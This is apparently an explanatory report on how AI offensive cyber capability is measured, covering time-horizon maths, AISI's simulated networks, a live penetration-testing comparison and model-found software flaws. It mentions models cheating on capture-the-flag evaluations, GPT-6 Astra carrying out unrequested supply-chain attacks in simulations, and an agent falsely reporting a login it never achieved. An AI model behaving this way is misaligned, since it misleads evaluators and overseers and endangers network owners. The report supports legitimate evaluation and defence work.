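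Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI says a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it. On those figures, the model was about 70 times faster, and its run reportedly cost $1.73. But this is a single task, among the longest in AISI's suite. AISI has timings from only a few people for its longest tasks, and another expert might have needed half or twice as long.

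Models may also have passed some of the tasks by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Capture-the-flag tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating because the automatic marking checks only whether the agent found the hidden text. An agent that reached it by a route the designers had overlooked would get full credit without using the skill the task was meant to test.

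New tasks also become too easy within months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of tasks on the first attempt in CyBench, a public set taken from professional-level contests. AISI is responding by creating new simulated networks, changing its existing ones, and adding active defences for the models to get past.

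### How evaluators calculate a time horizon

Pass rates from two task suites aren't comparable if one suite is harder. A time horizon partly solves this problem by measuring results by how long the tasks take humans.

To calculate a time horizon, evaluators start with a human time for every task. METR now has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that when several people have finished a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one very slow attempt has less influence.

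The evaluators then run the model on every task, usually several times, and fit the curve that Kwa and colleagues used, written here in doublings of task length:

logit(p) = b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)

As before, t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success and h₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and b is how much the logit falls each time t doubles. The software searches for the values of h₅₀ and b that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

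Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 0.7. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 doublings shorter than four hours. Four hours divided by 2^1.98 is 1.01 hours, so the 80% horizon is about one hour.

The same curve gives the chance of success for any other length:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
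|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A model with a "four-hour horizon" would still complete one in five tasks that take an expert two working days. But someone who needs 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take an expert about two and a half minutes.

Success falls faster with task length on some tests than on others. With b at 0.7, each doubling of length roughly halves the odds of success. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, found a median b of 1.03. At that value, a four-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a half, so converting one horizon into the other requires knowing b. On some benchmarks in the same study, b was close to zero, which means that longer questions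 were hardly more difficult for the models and the fitted horizons were mostly noise.

To measure progress, evaluators plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential trend. The doubling time is the number of months the trend takes to double. With a doubling time of eight months, horizons grow 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two, compared with almost 6-fold and 34-fold if the doubling time is 4.7 months.

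### Why human time is an imperfect scale

Nobody has shown that a model's chance of success follows a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, describes the curve as a convenient formula that isn't based on a theory of how models solve problems. The study also tried a formula in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two formulas gave similar but not identical horizons and ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking probably doesn't depend much on the choice of formula.

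A more serious difficulty is that tasks that take people a long time aren't always hard for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A task may take an expert a whole day because it involves reading a huge amount of code, which a model can do in minutes. The horizon averages over such cases, so it can't predict the result of any particular task.

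The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness". According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they score 3.2 out of 16 on average and none scores above 8. Like most capture-the-flag tasks, they have a clear scope, need little outside context and are marked automatically. A professional attempting a capture-the-flag task also knows that a solution exists, which isn't guaranteed when testing a company's systems for flaws. A twelve-hour horizon on capture-the-flag tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model could do any twelve-hour job in security.

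### Doubling times on the UK institute's tasks

AISI no longer relies entirely on estimated task lengths. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, uses measured times from human experts for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It reports horizons at 80% success, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

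Then AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend predicted. The suite was too easy to show how much better. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit on computing.

The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything up to 12 hours, a true horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours would produce almost the same results. AISI's margins of error for the two models are therefore very wide at the upper end. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and six long tasks would be too few to settle that even if the models had failed some of them.

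### How the token limit changes the horizon

AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, counting everything the agent reads and writes as it works. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. AISI kept the limit low to make older and newer models comparable, and because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The token limit holds newer models back more than older ones. In earlier tests, extra tokens rarely helped because agents lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes. But in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Around 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

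Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit affects them first. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and would use billions on a week of work. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million is therefore far too low for a task of this length.

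The token limit also hides some of the progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

More tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, and hacking suits this because an exploit either works or fails. New models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

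The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May, so the figure depends partly on extending the fitted curve past that point. Still, the same models had a horizon of 2 hours under the smaller limit, well within the range of the tasks, so there is little doubt that the smaller limit had reduced their performance.

### The Lyptus study

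Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made an independent estimate in 2026 using 291 tasks and working with ten offensive security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, which matches the 9.8-month figure.

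These horizons came from runs with two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Two laboratories testing the same model could therefore report results that far apart just because they set different token limits.

The accuracy of the 3.1-hour figure depends on the human times. Lyptus Research's call for participants, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered to pay security professionals to supply real times on tasks matched to their skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes the results as time estimates that the ten professionals "calibrated". This suggests that the human times are estimates based partly on the professionals' measured work, not timings of an expert on each of the 291 tasks.

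*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an earlier version of the research, shows how much this matters. It applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about five months, close to Lyptus's. But the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, whereas extending Lyptus's trend backwards would give them roughly an hour.

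Much of that tenfold difference probably comes from the human times. Peters relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate them, and he ran each model only once per task. For some contest tasks, he used the time of the first team to solve them. If a typical expert needs an hour and the fastest team needs ten minutes, this choice alone makes the model's horizon six times shorter. Peters later agreed that it could explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's. The doubling times hardly changed between the two studies, as expected with errors of this kind.

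Lyptus also found that GLM-5, an open-weight model from China, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. In July 2026 AISI reported a similar lag for newer models, with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performing about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

### Contests and the same puzzles a year later

In a contest, people and agents attempt the same tasks at the same time, so nobody has to estimate how long an expert would take. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, brought agents into two contests in 2025. In one, which had about 150 human teams, four agents each solved 19 of the 20 tasks. In the other, the best agent finished in the top 10%.

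The agents' score of 19 out of 20 is impressive, but the contest was too easy to separate the best competitors, since even a much stronger one could have scored only one point higher. A place in the top 10% also depends on who else enters, and open contests attract students and hobbyists as well as professionals. Palisade later entered GPT-5 in tougher competitions, and in two of them GPT-5 outperformed about 90% of the human teams.

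These results are out of date, because the models that competed are at least a year old. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, shows how much has changed since. It reuses capture-the-flag tasks from an earlier study with human participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Those participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder tasks, and the chatbots gave them no statistically significant benefit.

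The researchers then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models work as agents, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They needed little guidance, although a person sometimes had to step in when a process froze.

This doesn't show that the agents beat experts, because the participants ranged from novices to fairly advanced technical users. Some of the improvement also probably comes from the switch to Claude Code, which runs commands itself, from a chatbot, whose advice someone has to carry out, rather than from the change of model. In one case a model built on what a different model had left behind on the target, which saved it time and money. But a head start like this can't explain much of a change from almost no successes to a complete set.

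Sperisen and colleagues conclude that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation and that future tests probably need human defenders who can spot an attack and respond. Results from such tests would be harder to compare, because a model's score would depend on how good the defenders were.

### Ten professionals and several agents on a live network

The most realistic comparison took place on the computer science networks of a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten security professionals to carry out penetration testing, an authorised search for security flaws, on about 8,000 machines in use. Unlike the author of a puzzle, the organisers didn't know in advance what flaws existed.

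The professionals received $2,000 each and committed to at least ten hours of work. Several agents had the same assignment. One was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and a separate component checks the findings. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

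Each finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, which ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got a lower complexity score. The table shows some of the results.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
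| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second if scored on severity alone, but third if scored on complexity or on the number of valid findings. The winner had the advantage of having studied the network from outside before the official start.

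As a group, however, the ten professionals found 49 different flaws, while ARTEMIS found nine. Most of the 49 were found by only one or two people each. Ten people cost more than one agent, but an organisation that wants to know all its weaknesses would have learned much more from the group.

#### Cost and false alarms

The often-quoted cost of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. It outscored half the professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points. The version that came second, however, cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional.

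Still, the cheap version would have cost about $30 per valid finding over ten hours at those rates, compared with $66 for the mixed version and $87 for the average professional. These figures treat all findings as equally valuable and leave out the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

Someone also has to sort out ARTEMIS's false alarms. Each version submitted 11 findings, of which two were invalid for the mixed version and five for the GPT-5 version. Only two of the professionals' combined 71 findings were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the system had sent it back to the login page, an error that a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

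#### Where the agents and people differed

ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces because it worked through text commands. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a remote-control tool that they operated through a web page. ARTEMIS reported some minor problems in the same tool and moved on. But working with text helped it elsewhere. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw that none of the professionals found, in an old server whose web page modern browsers would not open.

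Unlike the professionals, ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, with up to eight models running in parallel. One professional noted a promising server and never went back to it. But the best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and look for something else.

To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some flaws, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of them, and it found each one at least once. This suggests that the agent had the technical skill to exploit these flaws but mainly struggled to recognise where to look. A capture-the-flag task removes much of that difficulty by directing the player to a target that has a flaw.

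The surrounding software mattered as much as the model. On the real network, GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. The gap almost disappeared on CyBench's puzzles, where GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers put down to chance.

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. Ten professionals are also too few for firm statistical conclusions. The agents ran on models from mid-2025, and newer models would probably do better. But real attackers would face more resistance than the agents did, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

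## Attacks on simulated company networks

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can use one flaw to get further into a network, a skill that ARTEMIS mostly lacked on the university network. The agent starts on one machine with a distant goal, such as taking control of a company's research systems. It has to work out for itself which machines stand between it and the goal, and how to get past them.

### What a range adds to single tasks

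A capture-the-flag task usually has one target, but on a range an agent has to choose among several, some of which lead nowhere. What it learns on one machine may become useful only hours later on another, so it needs to keep track of what it has found and tried. It also has to notice when a plan has failed and make a new one.

Even a small failure rate at each step compounds over a long attack. If an agent gets one try at each of n steps and succeeds at each with probability q, its chance of finishing is qⁿ, the same formula as for the VCT's all-or-nothing marking. On a range, though, the agent can often correct a mistake. A second try at every step raises its chance to (1 − (1 − q)²)ⁿ. The table applies both formulas to an attack with 32 steps.

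| Success rate at each step | Chance of finishing with one try per step | Chance of finishing with two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would almost never finish a long attack without retries, but usually would with them. This calculation is simplified, because real steps aren't independent and an agent that fails once may well repeat the mistake. But it shows why long attacks were so hard for earlier agents, which couldn't recover from errors, and how much an agent gains when it can retry without penalty.

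AI agents were still weak at multi-step hacking in spring 2025. In a contest that April, AI teams did as well as 403 human teams on simple, one-step problems, but people far outperformed them on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). This account comes from the contest's organiser, Hack The Box, which was launching a range for testing AI agents at the time.

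### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

One year later, a model finished a much longer attack. The Last Ones, the AISI range estimated to take a human 20 hours, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, according to SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the network as small and weakly defended, and AISI deliberately built a route through it.

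Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. No publicly released model had done so before then, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A version saved later in the model's training finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance.

AISI has published two figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range. Its first report on the model gave 2 completions in 10 attempts, and its May article gave 3 in 10. The extra completion could have come from repeating the test or rechecking the original runs, but the two figures are compatible either way. A model that completes the range 25% of the time in the long run would complete it in exactly two of ten attempts 28% of the time and in exactly three 25% of the time. The change is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5.5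 improved, and these figures can't reliably rank it against the first version of Mythos Preview.

Counting only completed attacks also leaves out how far the other attempts got. An agent that stops at the last of 32 steps counts as a failure, just like one that never leaves its first machine. In a real attack, the agent that reached the last step would already have done a lot of damage, or at least been able to.

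Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as factories and power stations. These attacks can have physical consequences, and they require knowledge of equipment that ordinary office networks don't have. Mythos Preview solved this range in 3 of 10 attempts, so its success wasn't limited to office networks. But Cooling Tower is also a simulation, and three completions are too few to show how reliably the model could do so again.

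### How AISI built Zero Energy

The builders of a range can guarantee that a solution exists by planting an attack route in it. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI used it to test whether models could discover and exploit a way through the network anyway. It published the results on 1 December 2026.

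The range took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company that also tests OpenAI's security with simulated attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on protecting their computers, helped review the security design.

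Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of its protections: single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches each computer for malicious activity). These are standard good practice, but many companies have only some of them.

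AISI asked the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network, and gave them no hints. To prove success, a model had to submit the stored form of the main administrator's password, which has only one correct value. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials or internet access. AISI also monitored their actions to keep them inside the test. This was a sensible precaution, given that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had described unrequested attacks by one of the models.

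A failure is harder to interpret when the network has no planted route. Until a model succeeded, AISI could not tell whether the network was secure or the models were too weak to find a way in.

### What the models did

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
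| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run is counted as a failure, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 62% to 99.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so neither model succeeded by luck.

GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra mainly because it finished sooner. Median cost divided by median time was about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the costs are calculated from OpenAI's public prices. They exclude the work of AISI's staff, who built the range and set up the models.

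GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit that AISI set when it calculated time horizons.

AISI found that the two Astra models approached the range much as a researcher would. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned about different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This required knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen anything like this behaviour in its earlier ranges. One reason may be that those ranges had a planted route, so models could finish them with known methods and had less need to invent new ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed new methods on Zero Energy and still failed, which suggests that the newer models have also improved.

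GPT-6 Astra came out about three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so the success rate rose from 0% to 100% in that time. The underlying improvement may be less dramatic. In a 32-step attack with no retries, raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 99.9% would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 97%. Completion rates on a simulated network therefore show little of an agent's progress until it is reliable enough at every step.

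Infosecurity Magazine describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The difficulty of the two ranges makes this a reasonable inference, but AISI's report covers only the three OpenAI models. Without a result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the models.

The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had already raised its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year, but progress was still faster than it forecast.

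### An easier start than intended

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and first break into its outward-facing machines. But an error in the range's router let them reach internal services directly from their starting machine. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", a starting position security testers often choose deliberately to find out how far an intruder could get after a first break-in.

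The most important limit on the result is that AISI didn't find out whether the models could have got into the research network from outside, only that they could gain control of it from inside. The extra step might have added a few hours or stopped them. Mistakes in router settings also happen on real networks, where attackers could exploit them, but the result doesn't show how the models would have done without this one.

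This didn't make the task easy, though. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't solve Zero Energy, and the Astra models still had no credentials and needed many hours of work. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test starting positions outside and inside the network separately.

### No defenders

Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system watched for an attack and responded. A security team could have disconnected a machine, changed passwords or shut down a suspicious account. Any of these might have undone hours of the agent's work.

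Zero Energy also had no defenders, so an agent could test one hypothesis after another without anyone reacting. This suited the models' research-like approach particularly well. On a real network, a failed attempt may trigger an alarm, so an attacker can't always try again. AISI didn't test whether the models could have experimented this way undetected.

Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to respond. Defenders would have had almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's median run, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would have fitted into a single night. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said such attacks would be detectable but warned that this helps only if defenders react in time.

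### Protections that AISI turned off or left out

AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well with its simulation. Credential Guard keeps login secrets away from programs that shouldn't have them. The models had to obtain a login secret, so turning Credential Guard off may have helped them. It is unclear whether leaving it on would have blocked their routes or only forced them to find others.

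The machines also lacked the latest security fixes. Their updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installed every update promptly would have been better protected. But the models had no internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they couldn't look up newly published flaws.

Zero Energy's network was small and stood entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts and some of their security tools. Zero Energy had none, so AISI's result doesn't show how well the models could attack such services. But the range had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, both of which help attackers on real networks. Its small size gave the models less to search through, though, so it is hard to say whether a larger network would have been easier or harder for them overall.

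### What the missing safeguards mean

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on their hacking abilities, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply ask the public version to carry out the same attacks. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths.

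That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but it doesn't give the chance of completing Zero Energy with safeguards on. A high refusal rate is more effective against a 15-hour attack because the model has to cooperate many times, but less so if a determined attacker keeps trying after a refusal. OpenAI also monitors accounts, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how much that would help.

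AISI notes that the result supports OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models at its "Critical" level for hacking. It treats its findings as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results, AISI says, and it didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker.

### The NCSC's reading

Zero Energy was better protected than many real organisations. Haigh therefore considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

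The models started inside Zero Energy. If they can take over a hardened network from inside, they can probably take over a weaker one from inside too, but to attack a real company on their own, they would also have to get in. There is good reason to think getting in is often the easier part. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC's annual review found years of neglected maintenance had left organisations without even basic protections. In the same article, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell says default passwords, weak credentials and poorly secured remote access are still common.

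According to the review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service. Zero Energy had no real users to phish, so the range may have been harder to enter than a typical company, even though AISI's router error made part of the work unnecessary.

Haigh's claim about "some share" of networks therefore seems justified, but nobody has measured that share. It could be a few companies with badly neglected networks or a large part of the economy. Testing on a range can't show which, because a range is only one network. That would require authorised tests on many real organisations, like those Lin and colleagues ran on one university network.

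The NCSC's advice doesn't depend on the exact number. It tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, partly because it expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. It also recommends removing unnecessary internet access, fixing flaws within hours, monitoring systems continuously, and replacing or disconnecting old systems that nobody can protect. Haigh acknowledges that none of this is new, but says it is now more urgent.

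### Whether this is superhuman

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy has a human score to compare with the models' scores. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is only an estimate. Zero Energy has no published estimate, and no human team appears to have tried to break into it.

Building the range and attacking it are different jobs. The builders had to design the company, set up its machines and try to close every route, while the models needed to find only one that was open. News reports have contrasted the five months people spent building the range with the five hours of the fastest attack, but that difference doesn't show that the models are more skilled than the builders.

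The closest thing to a human attempt is the NCSC's design review. Diario TI, citing another publication's summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. If so, the models found something that specialists had missed. But the tasks differed, because the reviewers were examining a design, while the models could experiment for hours on a running network. That network also contained the router error, which AISI's own review had overlooked.

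An average security professional might well fail on Zero Energy, because few people know network protocols, operating systems and cryptography well enough to invent new methods in all of them. Teams with a specialist in each field, which exist at companies like SpecterOps, would be much harder for an AI model to outperform. Without a trial, it is unclear whether they would succeed as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra or run out of time.

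At Lin and colleagues' rate of $60 an hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costs as much as 2.8 hours of a professional's time. Three professionals working 40 hours each would cost $7,200, about 43 times as much as the run. If the professionals succeeded just as often, the model would have no advantage in skill, but it would still let someone attempt far more attacks for the same money.

AISI could find out by hiring several professional teams to attack the next version of Zero Energy from the same starting positions as the models. Each team should have the same goal and no prior knowledge of the design, and AISI should record failed attempts and how long each successful one took. One team would be enough to show whether people can do it at all, but AISI would need several to learn whether the models are better than most professional teams.

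## Discoveries that human experts had not made

Zero Energy can't show whether people would have failed where the models succeeded, because no human team seems to have attacked it. But people have already looked for flaws in widely used programs and in encryption methods that specialists have studied for years. If a model finds a new flaw in one of these, it has succeeded where everyone who looked before it failed. It is also unlikely to have memorised the answer, since nobody had published it.

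Discoveries can still make a model look more capable than it is, because companies announce their successes. If a model attacks 50 encryption methods and finds a weakness in one, the public hears about that one. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, urged AI companies to report what they tried, which systems the model failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. These reports would help readers judge how much of a model's success was due to luck.

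A model can also succeed by searching more than anyone has before. Very few people have carefully read some widely used code, so a flaw may survive in it for twenty years even if it isn't hard to find. It is also hard to say who made a discovery if people chose the problem, steered the model away from dead ends or gave it their own unpublished findings.

### Flaws in widely used software

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company had it examine. These included several major cryptographic libraries, the collections of code that other programs use to encrypt data. The flaws in these libraries were programmers' mistakes in implementing the encryption methods, not weaknesses in the methods themselves.

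Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026 and at first gave access to only about 50 companies. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for companies that use the model to find flaws. Logan Graham, who leads its security testing, says its partners found "many thousands" of flaws of estimated high or critical severity, the top two grades, in a few weeks. Some partners found twice as many flaws as they normally would in a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

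If "a few weeks" means four, those partners were finding flaws about 26 times as fast as usual. This is one of the few comparisons with what professionals achieve in their normal work. But the baseline is a company's usual effort, which depends on how many people it pays to look for flaws, so the comparison is weak evidence of how one skilled person would do with the same code. Graham also said partners found flaws this quickly only "sometimes".

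Graham's figure is also an estimate. A suspected flaw is confirmed when someone reproduces it or the software's maintainers accept it. The figure doesn't separate confirmed flaws from the rest, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, the share of reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that models now find so many bugs that the people who sort, verify and fix them struggle to keep up. The number of confirmed flaws may therefore stay well below the number of real ones for some time.

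### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts evaluate Mythos Preview. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. These figures are relative, so if Opus 4.6 had missed 20 of 100 flaws, a 42% reduction would mean that Mythos Preview missed about 12.

XBOW also compared several models by the number of flaws each found for every one it missed. The ratio was about 11 for Mythos Preview, 7.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and between 2 and 5 for the others. Mythos Preview therefore found about 92% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 about 88%, so the gap between them is much smaller than it looks from the ratios.

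This part of XBOW's evaluation measured how well models find known flaws, because XBOW could count the flaws a model missed only if it already knew about them. The ten experts ran the test but did not compete in it. The result closest to a discovery was that Mythos Preview found flaws in the V8 sandbox in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The sandbox is meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the part of the browser that runs websites' code. Earlier models had produced only false alarms when tested on it.

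XBOW was most impressed by how well Mythos Preview reads source code, but found that this ability has limits. Many flaws come from a system's settings, or from how parts that are secure on their own work together. Even when the flaw was entirely in the code, the model did worse without a running system to test than without the source code.

The model was also weaker at tasks that required judgement. XBOW rated it "fair" at threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and "mediocre" at deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW described its answers on the second task as technically right but practically wrong. Cost was another drawback, since Anthropic had said the model might cost five times as much as an Opus model. The Decoder reports that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. XBOW recommends using several models together.

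### Weaknesses in the encryption methods themselves

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption methods, as well as faults in the code that implements them. The mathematical weaknesses are more convincing evidence of expert-level ability, because specialists compete to attack encryption methods and publish what they find.

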